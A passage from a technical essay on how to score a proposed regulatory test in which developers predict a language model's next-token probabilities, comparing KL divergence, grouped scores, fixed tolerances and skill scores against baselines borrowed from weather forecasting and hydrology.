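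A better option is to leave the probabilities as they are and add a category for all other tokens. The target distribution becomes (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the halved prediction becomes (0.35, 0.10, 0.55), with a KL divergence of 0.45. If the examiner fixes the categories in advance, this is an ordinary logarithmic score on a smaller set of outcomes, so it is proper for the grouped distribution. Econometricians use a similar method, the censored likelihood score, which keeps full detail inside a region of interest and only the total probability outside it. Waghmare and Ziegel mention many proposals for focusing proper scores on such regions.

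The grouped score is one part of the full one:

KL divergence over all tokens = grouped KL divergence + (target's probability for other tokens × KL divergence among them)

In the earlier example with 50,000 unlikely tokens, the grouped divergence is zero and the entire 0.23 penalty comes from the second term. An examiner who can read all of p can therefore report the two terms separately, which answers the objection about vocabulary size while keeping the logarithm. However, the grouped score omits errors within the "other" category. With k = 2, predictor A gets a perfect grouped score, because its only mistake was to move probability from the fourth token to the third.

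Grading only the most probable token can also reward developers for taking probability away from a token that they know the examiner will not grade. Suppose they think the target distribution is equally likely to be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) or (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and the examiner will grade only the token that turns out to be most probable. Their honest report is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with an expected grouped divergence of 0.02. If they instead report (0.5, 0.5, 0), the grouped divergence is zero in both cases, even though they have ruled out a token that the model produces a fifth of the time.

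To prevent this, the examiner should tell the developers which tokens count toward the score before they make their predictions. A list of the target model's top tokens would give away part of the answer, especially if it were in order of probability. The examiner could instead list a reference model's top tokens, though that list might miss some of the target's top tokens.

Grouping also helps an examiner with limited access to the model. Some commercial interfaces reveal log-probabilities for only a few of the most probable tokens. The examiner can subtract their total probability from one to get the probability of all the others, and then compute the grouped KL divergence exactly. The examiner can't compute the full KL divergence, because the hidden tokens could add any amount to it. Their effect on the bounded scores is limited. If the hidden tokens have 2% of the probability in both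 distributions, they can add at most 0.02 to the total variation and 0.0008 to the Brier divergence.

### Turner's wording taken literally

The most literal version of Turner's log-probability error averages the absolute difference between log p and log q over the vocabulary, weighting tokens either equally or by their target probabilities. The two weightings rank the predictors in the table in opposite orders. With equal weights, A's error is 1.18 and B's is 0.15. With target-probability weights, A's is 0.06 and B's is 0.16.

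Neither version is proper. With equal weights, the best report for each token is a median of the predictor's beliefs, so a predictor that thinks one of two candidate distributions is more likely does best to report that one alone, as under total variation. Target weights reduce this distortion but do not remove it. For example, if a predictor gives a 60% chance that the target distribution is (0.9, 0.1) and a 40% chance that it is (0.1, 0.9), its honest report for the first token is 0.58, but it minimises its expected error by reporting 0.625.

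Turner's tolerance is not a proper score because it uses an absolute value. Without it, the version with target weights becomes Σ p (log p − log q), which is KL divergence, so the tolerance needs only a small correction to become proper.

### How often the choice changes the ranking

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. How often they do depends on the forecasters and the questions.

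Bickel simulated groups of up to 200 people who assigned probabilities to several possible answers, one of which was correct. With two answers, the quadratic and logarithmic scores always gave the same ranking. In groups of 200, the average rank correlation between the two scores was 0.983 with four answers and 0.956 with eight. But with eight answers, a tenth of the people lost at least 11% in rank when the quadratic score replaced the logarithmic one. The simulation probably understates the disagreement, because everyone in it gave the correct answer at least as much probability as an even guess would. This excluded near-zero probabilities for the correct answer, where the two scores differ most.

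Bickel also used real exam results from a Stanford University course, where 1,030 students over five years gave probabilities for the four possible answers to each question. The quadratic and logarithmic scores ranked the students by total marks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991. But on one question, a tenth of the students would have lost at least 21% in rank under the quadratic score. The course used logarithmic scoring, so the students had a strong reason to avoid probabilities near zero.

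Merkle and Steyvers found a much larger difference between Brier and logarithmic rankings for ten members of the public who forecast the same 21 yes-or-no world events. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.15. One forecaster ranked third under the Brier score but last under the logarithmic score because several of their extreme forecasts were wrong. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, but the case shows that the choice of score can still matter after averaging over 21 questions.

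In the same project, Merkle and Steyvers compared 624 forecasters with the crowd's average forecast. The average beat 519 of them under the Brier score and a similar share under the logarithmic score, but only 333 under another strictly proper score that put more emphasis on low-probability forecasts. So the Brier and logarithmic scores can give similar results when comparing a group with a baseline but different results for the individuals in it.

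These studies scored forecasts against single outcomes, with far fewer possible answers than a language model has tokens. An examiner who can read p avoids the luck of a single draw, but different scores can still rank the same predictions differently, as A and B show. In Bickel's simulations, disagreement between scores also grew with the number of possible answers. Merkle and Steyvers note that proper scores constrain forecasters much more than they constrain whoever chooses the score. An examiner who chose the score after seeing the predictions could sometimes determine the winner, so the examiner should specify the score, and any smoothing or grouping, before anyone submits a prediction.

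## The case for a fixed tolerance

Turner's fixed tolerance is the simplest way to decide how low a score must be to pass. If the score is KL divergence, the tolerance is a number of nats per token. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.

### A critical level of error

Turner accepted that developers could predict some of a language model's output without understanding the model, because models learn from text and developers can know which words tend to follow which. Turner called such statistics the lowest-hanging fruit and argued that they reduce error only to a certain level. Below that level, a predictor can improve only by modelling the circuits inside the network, which are groups of parameters that together carry out one step of the computation, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. Developers who predicted that well would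 have worked out an important part of the program the network has learned, though not all of it.

Many programs would give roughly the right probabilities on a few hundred prompts. As the tolerance shrinks, fewer fit, and Turner hoped the ones left would resemble the real one. Turner suspected that exact output probabilities leak information about a model's internals, but was very unsure how much. Turner also agreed that 200 distributions might be too few to single out the right program, and expected the test to fail if the tolerance was too loose or the prompts too alike.

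The argument works only if low-effort methods can't reduce error below some level, and going lower requires understanding the model.

### A public number

A fixed tolerance has practical merits even if no critical level exists. The government can publish the number before anyone trains a model, and developers can track their progress towards it. The number is hard to renegotiate because a company that fails can't complain that the examiner compared it with too strong a competitor. Results from different years are comparable if the prompts and units stay the same. The government can also announce when it will tighten the tolerance.

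A fixed tolerance also penalizes companies for making their models less predictable. If a company changes its model so that everyone finds it harder to predict, the company's own error rises, and it has to decide whether the change is worth a higher risk of failing. Under a skill score, the baseline's error would rise as well, which might cancel the penalty. Turner also had in mind companies that ask for quick approval because they have only slightly retrained an approved model. If the developers understand what they changed, they should be able to meet the same tolerance again.

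A fixed tolerance could be too strict for anyone to meet. Turner thought that predicting even the two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters would probably require solving superposition, in which networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. One commenter asked whether anyone could pass the test on an obviously safe model, such as a retrained version of the small open model Llama 7B. Chan warns that accurate prediction may stay difficult even after extensive work on a model, and that a regulator's test may need a different standard from a company's internal one.

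### What a tolerance means

The examiner can interpret a tolerance without referring to any other model. At an average KL divergence of e nats per token, the evidence that a text came from p rather than q reaches 20 to 1 after about 3/e tokens, because ln 20 is about 3.

Pinsker's inequality turns the same number into a limit on total variation:

total variation ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats limits total variation to at most 0.1. *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) uses this inequality to limit the error in the probability of an event. For example, if the event is that the next token is one that usually begins a refusal, the developers' predicted probability would be within ten percentage points of the model's actual probability. If 0.02 is an average over many prompts, the average total variation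 is still at most 0.1, but it can be higher on individual prompts.

| Tolerance (nats per token) | Tokens for odds of 20 to 1 | Highest average total variation | KL divergence over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.22 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 150 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 0.02 | 1 |

Ten percentage points is a useful limit for common events but a poor one for rare events. If the model refuses one request in a hundred, developers could understate that rate by a factor of 19, and the divergence on whether the model refuses would still be only 0.02.

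In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) found that the scores models give to their whole vocabulary, sorted from highest to lowest, fall roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of rank. They kept the top 500 scores exactly and replaced the others with a formula with two adjustable numbers. The result differed from the true distribution by an average of 0.008 on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, which for small errors corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.03. So developers who knew the 500 leading probabilities exactly, and the correct order of the other tokens, would pass at a KL tolerance of 0.1 but could easily fail at 0.01.

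A small divergence per token guarantees much less about whole texts. At 0.01 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality is uninformative above 2 nats, because its upper bound on total variation exceeds 1, the largest value total variation can take. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* gives a second bound, √(1 − exp(−KL)), which is always below 1. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), this bound is tighter than Pinsker's above 1.594 nats. At 10 nats it is 0.99998, so the predicted and actual distributions of whole texts could have almost no overlap.

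A KL divergence of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens can correspond to a large or small total variation, depending on where the errors fall. If the developers make small, independent errors of the same size at every token, the total variation is about 0.97, and a statistician could nearly always tell which of the two distributions a text came from. If they instead predict nine texts in ten almost perfectly and give the tenth a probability of practically zero, the total variation is only about 0.1, even though they have missed a tenth of the model's outputs.

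*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied the same problem for models that imitate human text. It showed that, in the worst case, an average divergence of e per token barely constrains the properties of texts longer than about 1/e tokens. Its measurements suggest that this matters in practice. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicted human text, its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 24 equally likely words, but this rose to 61 when it wrote long texts of its own. The predictions of developers who pass the test one token at a time might drift in the same way if they had to predict an entire answer from its prompt.

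A regulator who wanted to limit total variation to 0.1 over whole answers of 1,000 tokens would have to set the tolerance at 0.00002 nats per token. Turner's argument doesn't depend on such an extreme tolerance, because it concerns how the model computes each step. Even at a tolerance of 0.01 nats per token, a reader who knew both distributions would typically need a page of text to tell them apart.

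### How far cheap methods get

There is good evidence that simple corpus statistics stall. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared language models with rules based on n-grams, which are short runs of tokens. One rule looks for the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there, in proportion to how often it did. Its average total variation from the target model was 0.47 for a model trained on simple children's stories and 0.60 for a larger one trained on Wikipedia. By Pinsker's inequality, the average KL divergence must be at least 0.43 and 0.72 nats. (Without smoothing it is infinite, because the rule gives zero to every continuation it has never seen.)

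Nguyen reports much better agreement from choosing the best of 378 rules for each prompt. The best rule's most probable token matched the model's 79% of the time on the stories and 68% on Wikipedia. But Nguyen chose each rule after looking at the model's output, which developers taking the test could not do, and says the result describes the predictions rather than explains them. Even with this hindsight, the average total variation was 0.27 on the stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia, so no choice among these rules could bring the average KL divergence below 0.15 or 0.30, respectively. Nguyen left out more refined n-gram methods, which might do somewhat better.

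Larger models also seem to move further from simple statistics. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tried to explain the log-probabilities that models gave to words in web sentences. They used only how common each word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. Early in training, these three factors explained up to 98% of the variance. The share then fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half even at 12 billion parameters. The method favors the simple factors, since Michaelov and colleagues fitted the factors' weights to each model's own output and looked only at the word that came next in the text.

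Researchers who study circuits are also still some way from meeting a tight tolerance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about ten times the size of Turner's example, into roughly 10,000 simple active parts, of which only 205 on average mattered at any position in a text. Keeping only the parts that the method marked as important raised the model's average penalty on ordinary text from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02 nats per token. The original model had a penalty that high when it was 8 to 12% of the way through its training.

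The increase of 0.23 to 0.31 nats is only a rough guide to the KL divergence, because people, not the target model, wrote the text. In a harsher check, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to switch off supposedly unimportant parts. The KL divergence from the target model reached 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The parts are also pieces of the target model's own weights, so running them on a computer comes close to running the model, which the test forbids. Turner's doubt about small models still looks reasonable, although researchers can now take apart a larger model than the one Turner had in mind.

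This supports the first half of Turner's argument, since a tolerance of 0.1 would exclude every rule that Nguyen tried. It does not show that only people who understand the circuits could get below 0.1, because another language model trained on similar text might do so without anyone understanding either model. Nobody has yet found a level of error that separates understanding from imitation, so a government that chose a number today would be guessing.

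### Easy prompts and hard prompts

The same tolerance can be lenient or severe depending on the prompts. Models are nearly certain about most of the tokens they write. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of a million tokens of written reasoning and found that four-fifths had an entropy below 0.672, slightly less than that of an even choice between two tokens. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the most predictable 60% of tokens contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. According to *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), word endings, code and parts of formulas tend to have low entropy, while connecting words such as "since" and "therefore" have high entropy.

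Low entropy does not guarantee an easy prediction, because a model can assign high probability to a surprising token. But anyone can guess most word endings. Suppose the developers' predictions diverge from the model's distributions by an average of 0.01 on obvious continuations like these and 0.30 on open ones. If 80% of the test positions are obvious, their overall average is 0.068 and they pass at a tolerance of 0.1. If half are obvious, their average is 0.155 and they fail, even though they know the model equally well.

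Supporters of a fixed tolerance can reply that the government should also fix the mix of prompts, for example a quarter each of code, factual questions, conversation and fiction. The prompts could still be new each time. This solves most of the problem, but not all of it if the examiner tests positions within the model's own continuations, as the chain rule requires. Even with identical prompts, a model that writes long, repetitive answers would produce more easy-to-predict positions than a terse one.

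### Vocabulary and units

A tolerance of 0.1 is also ambiguous without a unit. Since 0.1 bits is about 0.069 nats, a developer with an error of 0.08 nats would pass if the tolerance is in nats but fail if it is in bits. A published rule can avoid this ambiguity by stating the unit.

Tokens are a more awkward unit, because each developer chooses its own vocabulary. Suppose one model's tokens average four bytes of text (a byte is one letter in plain English) and another's average three. A text of 12,000 bytes is 3,000 tokens for the first model and 4,000 for the second. With a tolerance of 0.1 nats per token, the first developer may be wrong by 300 nats and the second by 400. The second is allowed a third more error on the same text, which could tempt developers to choose a smaller vocabulary to pass. Michaelov and colleagues had a similar problem when comparing models with different vocabularies,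 so they counted n-grams in words and tested only words that were a single token for every model.

The best remedy is to divide the total divergence by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens. The chain rule justifies this for KL divergence. In the example, a tolerance of 0.025 nats per byte would allow each developer a total of 300 nats. Per-byte figures still vary between languages and alphabets, since many scripts need two or three bytes per character. The examiner should therefore compare models on the same mix of languages.

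### Separate tolerances

The government could also set a separate tolerance for each type of prompt and require developers to meet all of them. Developers could then no longer make up for poor predictions of how the model responds to attempts to turn it into an autonomous agent with good predictions of routine code. But the government would have to justify a public list of tolerances instead of a single number, and companies could lobby over every entry. A tolerance of 0.05 nats might be lax for code and impossible to meet for the opening of a story, and the government can find out only by measuring how well an actual predictor does on each.

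## The case for measuring skill against a baseline

To know whether a tolerance of 0.05 nats is lax or impossible to meet, a government has to see how well another predictor does on the same prompts. Weather forecasters routinely make this kind of comparison. A temperature forecast that is wrong by two degrees on average may be good for a continental city in spring, but would be useless for a tropical island where the temperature hardly changes. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, suggests comparing a forecast with one that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare.

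Comparing developers with a baseline makes their score depend less on the mix of easy and hard prompts. In the earlier example, the developers' average divergence was 0.068 when 80% of the positions were obvious and 0.155 when half were. Suppose a baseline's divergence is twice as high as theirs on both kinds of prompt. Its averages are then 0.136 and 0.310, so the skill score is 0.5 both times. The score is identical only because the ratio is the same for easy and hard prompts, but similar ratios would still remove much of the effect of the mix.

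### Climatology and persistence

The two usual baselines in meteorology are climatology and persistence. A climatology normally draws on at least 30 years of records. Jupp, Lowe and colleagues (2011) point out in *On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* that the climatology itself is a valid forecast but not a very useful one. The equivalent of climatology for a language model is the average of its target distributions over many prompts.

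The closest equivalent of persistence is the previous version of the target model. Suppose a company slightly retrains an approved model, and the new output distributions diverge from the old ones by 0.01 on average. Developers who can predict the old model almost perfectly would pass at a tolerance of 0.02 by predicting that nothing has changed. Their skill score against the old model would be about zero, which is fair because they have shown no knowledge of what the retraining did.

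According to Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists generally agree that the most accurate naive method should be the baseline. Which one that is depends on how fast the weather changes. Measure temperature as a departure from the seasonal average, with a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between today's departure and the one on the day of the forecast. The mean squared errors are:

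climatology: 1

persistence: 2(1 − r)

best combination of the two: 1 − r²

Persistence is better than climatology when r is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 both have an error of 1, but a combination of the two, which forecasts half of today's departure from the average, has an error of 0.75. A forecaster with an error of 0.5 would have a skill score of 0.50 against either method alone and 0.33 against the combination. Murphy was surprised that meteorologists seldom used the combination as a baseline, though they had known about it for some thirty years. Using it would have lowered many published skill scores.

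Some climate scientists use a combined baseline. Lloyd-Hughes (2004) describes ENSO-CLIPER, a statistical model of El Niño that combines persistence, the recent trend and climatology. Knaff and Landsea designed it as a "no skill" control for testing more sophisticated models.

An examiner of language models could do the same by mixing the outputs of several baselines. The best mixture is never worse than the best single baseline, since it could give that baseline all the weight. The examiner should choose the weights using prompts outside the test, because fitting them to the test would give the mixed baseline an unfair advantage.

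### Detail and calibration

A skill score against the average distribution has an exact interpretation. It comes from a result that Murphy derived for the Brier score and that Bröcker (2018), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends to every strictly proper score with a finite number of outcomes:

expected penalty = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the expected penalty of climatology. Resolution measures how much the outcome frequencies following different forecasts differ from climatology, so higher is better. The reliability term, despite its name, measures how unreliable the forecasts are. It is above zero if, for example, it rains on 60% of the days given a 90% chance of rain.

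When the examiner knows p, the derivation takes two steps. Group together all the prompts for which the predictor reports the same q, and let m be the average target distribution in that group. The identity behind the propriety of KL divergence then gives

average KL(p‖q) = average KL(p‖m) + average KL(m‖q)

where KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence with p as the target. The first term on the right is the detail the predictor missed by treating different prompts alike. The second is miscalibration, which the predictor could have removed by reporting m instead of q.

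Now apply the same identity to the average target distribution over all prompts, written p̄:

average KL(p‖p̄) = average KL(p‖m) + average KL(m‖p̄)

The left side is the baseline's error. It is also the mutual information between prompt and token, which is how much the prompt reveals, on average, about the token the model will produce next. The last term is the resolution. Subtracting the first equation from the second and dividing by the mutual information gives

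skill score = (resolution − reliability) / mutual information

For example, a model might answer each of four equally common prompts with "yes" or "no". The predictor can tell only that the model favours "yes" on the first two and "no" on the last two.

| Prompt | Target probability of "yes" | Predicted probability | Average target for that prediction (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
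| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The mutual information is 0.225 nats and the resolution is 0.193. The predictor loses 0.032 nats to missed detail and 0.044 to miscalibration, so its average divergence is 0.077 and its skill score is 0.66. More than half of its error is overconfidence, even though it is exactly right on two of the four prompts. Its skill score would be 0.86 if it reported 0.8 and 0.2, but −1.05 if it reported 0.99 and 0.01, which is far worse than predicting even odds for every prompt.

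A negative skill score does not prove that a predictor knows less than the baseline. Bröcker makes a similar point about forecasters. If one forecaster's information includes everything that another's forecasts reveal, the first has at least as much resolution but can still score worse if its forecasts are unreliable. When neither forecaster's information includes the other's, the ranking probably depends on the choice of score.

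A predictor that reports tens of thousands of probabilities for a full vocabulary will almost never report the same distribution twice. Every group then contains a single prompt, m equals p, and the formula counts the whole error as miscalibration, so the examiner needs a coarser method. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert calculates the two terms from the average scores of the original forecast, a recalibrated version and climatology. An examiner could recalibrate all of a predictor's distributions with one adjustment, fitted on separate prompts, that makes them more or less confident. The improvement in the score would show how much of the error came from general overconfidence or underconfidence.

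Skill scores in weather forecasting tend to be lower because the ideal forecast there names the outcome, as *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it. Scored that way, on the tokens drawn, someone who knew all four target distributions in the table would have a skill score of only 0.32, because the tokens are partly random. The same person would score 1 in the proposed test, so a pass mark borrowed from meteorology would mean something different here.

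### Choosing the baseline

A skill score depends heavily on the baseline. If the developers' average divergence is 0.08, their skill score is 0.96 against a baseline with a divergence of 2.0, but 0.20 against one with a divergence of 0.10.

The easiest baseline gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a target distribution with an entropy of 1 nat, the baseline's divergence from the target is 9.8 nats. A predictor with a divergence of 1 nat would have a skill score of 0.90, although a reader who knew the predicted and target distributions could usually tell them apart within a few tokens.

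Other baselines are harder to beat:

| Baseline | What the examiner needs | What a predictor must add to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | The size of the vocabulary | Some tokens are more common than others |
| Average token frequencies | A sample of the model's distributions | Some use of the prompt |
| Average frequencies for each type of prompt | The same sample, sorted by type | Differences between prompts of one type |
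| N-gram rules | A large collection of text | Patterns longer or subtler than short runs of tokens |
| People without detailed knowledge of the model | Volunteers and time | Something that outsiders do not know |
| Another public language model | Access to that model | How the target differs from a typical model |
| The previous version of the target | The company's cooperation | What the latest training changed |
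| A model from the same recipe with another seed | A second training run | What is particular to this one model |

The order is approximate, because a previous version may be very close to the target after a minor update and far from it after a major one. The last baseline is realistic mainly for small research models, since a second full training run of a large commercial system might cost about as much as the first.

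Murphy's rule is to use the most accurate baseline, but it applies to naive methods, and a modern language model is not one. A reference model may capture most of what a skilled developer could know about ordinary text, so failing to beat it would not show that the developer knows nothing. But a baseline that is much too weak lets almost anyone pass. An examiner can publish skill scores against several baselines with little extra work, but has to choose one for the pass mark before the test.

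A baseline is unusable if its divergence is close to the noise floor. If repeated runs of the target model differ by 0.001 and the baseline's divergence is 0.002, that variation could change the skill score by a large amount.

### Cut-offs in weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes some of the best-known skill scores. It often turns them into lead times, which are the number of days ahead that its forecasts stay above a chosen level of skill. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, give these cut-offs:

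| Forecast | Measure | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500 hPa pressure level, single forecast | Anomaly correlation | 80% |
| Temperature at the 850 hPa level, probability forecast | CRPS skill score | 25% |
| Rain and snow over 24 hours, single forecast | SEEPS skill score | 45% |
| Rain and snow over 24 hours, probability forecast | CRPS skill score | 10% |

The 500 hPa level is roughly five and a half kilometres up and the 850 hPa level about one and a half. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that it adds up the Brier scores for whether the outcome falls below each possible value. SEEPS scores rainfall forecasts in categories such as dry, light and heavy.

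Anomaly correlation is the correlation between the predicted and observed departures from climatology. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, relate it to skill scores that use climatology as the baseline. For forecasts with no average bias, a correlation of 0.8 allows a squared-error skill score of at most 0.8², or 0.64. If the predicted departures are also as large as the observed ones, the skill score is 0.60.

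ECMWF reported that in 2024 the lead time for the 25% temperature mark over Europe exceeded ten days for the first time. Haiden and colleagues describe the score as consistently high in the following year. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier credit a November 2024 upgrade with improving ECMWF's probability forecasts of the upper air more than any other single upgrade since 2011.

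There are sensible reasons for where the cut-offs sit, but those reasons do not show how much skill is enough, so the cut-offs are not pass marks. Haiden and colleagues explain that ECMWF chose the 45% mark for rain to describe skill three to four days ahead, and the 10% mark to describe skill about seven days ahead. To compare weather centres, they used an anomaly correlation of 86% because every centre's forecasts ran long enough to drop to that level. *ECMWF's forecast performance* (Haiden, 2024) had used 85% a year earlier.

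ECMWF's method may be more useful to an examiner of language models than the percentages. ECMWF sets a fixed level of skill and reports how difficult a forecast can be before skill drops below it. An examiner could similarly report the largest model whose output distributions developers can predict with a skill score of, say, 0.25. This would show progress from a two-layer model to one with a billion parameters long before anyone could pass the test on a commercial system.

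ECMWF also uses a fixed limit, much like Turner's tolerance but applied to each forecast. It counts a temperature forecast as having a large error when its CRPS exceeds 5 degrees. The share of five-day forecasts with such errors fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. Meteorologists evidently see no conflict between measuring skill and limiting absolute error.

### When the baseline changes

A skill score can rise because the baseline got worse. Haiden and colleagues report large gains over persistence in forecasts for the third and fourth weeks ahead in recent winters. They link these gains to unusually poor persistence forecasts, apparently because the northern hemisphere had few long spells of settled weather patterns. Similarly, if a new version of a language model behaves less like the old one, persistence does worse, and the developers' skill score can rise even if their predictions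 are no better.

ECMWF compares its current forecasts with those from ERA5, an older version of its system that does not change from year to year. When the current system's rainfall score started falling in 2022, ERA5's score fell too, so Haiden and colleagues attributed the decline to the weather. For probability forecasts, they turn ERA5's single forecast into a bell curve, using its average error and spread over the previous 30 days, and call the result a challenging benchmark.

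An examiner could freeze a public reference model in the same way and use it every year. If its error rose, this year's prompts might be harder, or the target model might have become less predictable. To help distinguish these causes, the examiner could run an old target model on the new prompts.

Even a frozen baseline eventually becomes too weak. Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's medium-range machine-learning forecasts typically have errors 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based forecasts. If the errors were 10% lower, the physics-based forecast would have a skill score of about −0.11 against the machine-learning forecast, even if it easily beat climatology.

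If the examiner instead measures the baseline's error once and reuses that number, a required skill score is equivalent to a fixed tolerance. For example, if the baseline's error is 0.10 and the required skill score is 0.20, the developers pass with an average divergence of 0.08 or less. So supporters of the two thresholds disagree mainly about whether to measure the baseline again on each new set of prompts. A baseline can also help a government choose its tolerance.

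### Hydrology's satisfactory score

Hydrologists have a widely used pass mark for models of river flow. They judge these models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the river's average flow. This is a skill score with a simple baseline. Under guidelines that Daniel Moriasi and colleagues published in 2007, a model of monthly flow is satisfactory if its efficiency is above 0.5 and it also meets limits on other errors.

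The flow of a snow-fed river may rise every spring and fall every autumn. If this seasonal pattern accounts for 80% of the variance, a table of average flows for each calendar month has an efficiency of 0.8, well above 0.5, even though it contains no information about this year's snow or rain. A good model of a river with irregular floods and no seasonal pattern might not reach 0.5.

The hydrologist Jan Seibert and colleagues responded by proposing a lower and an upper benchmark for each river. The lower benchmark is a simple model that hasn't been fitted to the river's measured flow, and it shows how much of the score is possible without local knowledge. The upper benchmark is the same model after fitting, and it shows roughly what score the available data allow, though a more complex model can sometimes beat it.

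An examiner could use n-gram rules as the lower benchmark and a sister model, trained with the same recipe but a different seed, as the upper one. Suppose the divergence is 0.50 nats for the n-gram rules, 0.05 for the sister model, and 0.08 for the developers. The developers have then covered 0.42 of the 0.45 nats between the benchmarks, or 93%. This is easier to interpret than a skill score of 0.84 against the n-gram rules alone, because it shows how close the developers are to matching the sister model.

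### False skill from mixing prompts

Weather forecasting has a problem similar to hydrology's seasonal one. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can do no better than draw at random from each island's own climate. They simulated 40,000 days and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. The correct skill score is zero. But when they pooled the islands and used their average climate as the baseline, the score was positive, and it rose as one island became warmer and the other colder.

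The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 after every prompt that contains code and 0.1 after every prompt that contains conversation, and the two types are equally common. The average probability is 0.5. A predictor that knows only the type of prompt and these two probabilities has a divergence of zero and a skill score of 1 against this average. If the baseline were instead the average for each type, it would also be perfect, so there would be no skill to measure.

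In the four-prompt example, prompts of the same type differ a little, and a predictor that knows only each prompt's type and that type's average distribution still has a skill score of 0.86. The overall average distribution is therefore a poor baseline for a test that mixes programming, fiction and several languages. Recognising a prompt's language would be enough to remove much of the baseline's error.

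Hamill and Juras also found a large effect in real forecasts. They scored predictions of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States during 25 winters, using the equitable threat score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for random guessing. Pooling the whole country gave a score of 0.415. When they sorted locations into six groups by how often it rained that much and scored each group separately, the average was about 0.28, and forecasts for most places scored far below the pooled figure.

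Part of that gap comes from unequal weighting. In another simulation, Hamill and Juras gave one island forecasts with no skill and the other island very good forecasts. As the weather on the second island became more variable, the combined score moved closer to that island's score, because places with more uncertain weather had more influence on the result.

Two groups of prompts show the same effect in the proposed test:

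| Type of prompt | Baseline's divergence | Developers' divergence | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a story | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Dangerous request | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both, pooled | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

A regulator who saw only the pooled figure would not know that the developers have no skill on dangerous requests. The plain average of the two skill scores is 0.375, which is still a poor summary if the second group matters more. Hamill and Juras prefer a separate score for each group and recommend a weighted average only when someone needs a single number.

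An average of skill scores across groups can be unstable when the groups are small. If a baseline is almost perfect on one group, with a divergence of 0.0001, a developer with a divergence of 0.01 gets a skill score of −99 there. An examiner would need to merge such groups or set a minimum for the baseline's divergence.

Hamill and Juras's most useful advice is to first check that the scoring method gives a forecast of climatology a score of zero. An examiner could run a similar check by submitting the average distribution for each prompt type as if it were a developer's prediction. If this submission gets a high skill score, developers can score well against the chosen baseline just by knowing how outputs differ between prompt types.

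The examiner should estimate these averages from prompts outside the test, because an average taken from the test prompts contains part of each answer and makes the baseline look too good. With 200 prompts, each target distribution makes up 1/200 of the average, so the baseline's mean KL divergence cannot exceed ln 200, or 5.3 nats, however different the prompts are.

### Hedging towards the baseline

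Dividing by a baseline can also make a proper score improper when the examiner calculates a skill score for each prompt and then averages them.

Suppose the baseline gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the developers think the target model is equally likely to give it 0.6 or 0.95. Their honest report is 0.775. The baseline's divergence from the target is 0.020 if the target's probability is 0.6 and 0.495 if it is 0.95, so the same error by the developers lowers their skill score about 25 times as much when the target's probability is 0.6. They would maximise their expected skill score by reporting 0.61, which is much closer to the baseline than their honest report.

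If the examiner averages the divergences before dividing, a single prompt among hundreds hardly changes the baseline's average, so the distortion almost disappears. For the same reason, it is safe enough to compute a separate skill score for each of four large groups of prompts, but not for each of 200 prompts.

### A control group

None of the computed baselines shows how well a reasonably informed person could do. Chan's proposed control group would help answer that. In Chan's test, developers see the results of an initial set of evaluations before they predict how the model will do on a second, more varied set.

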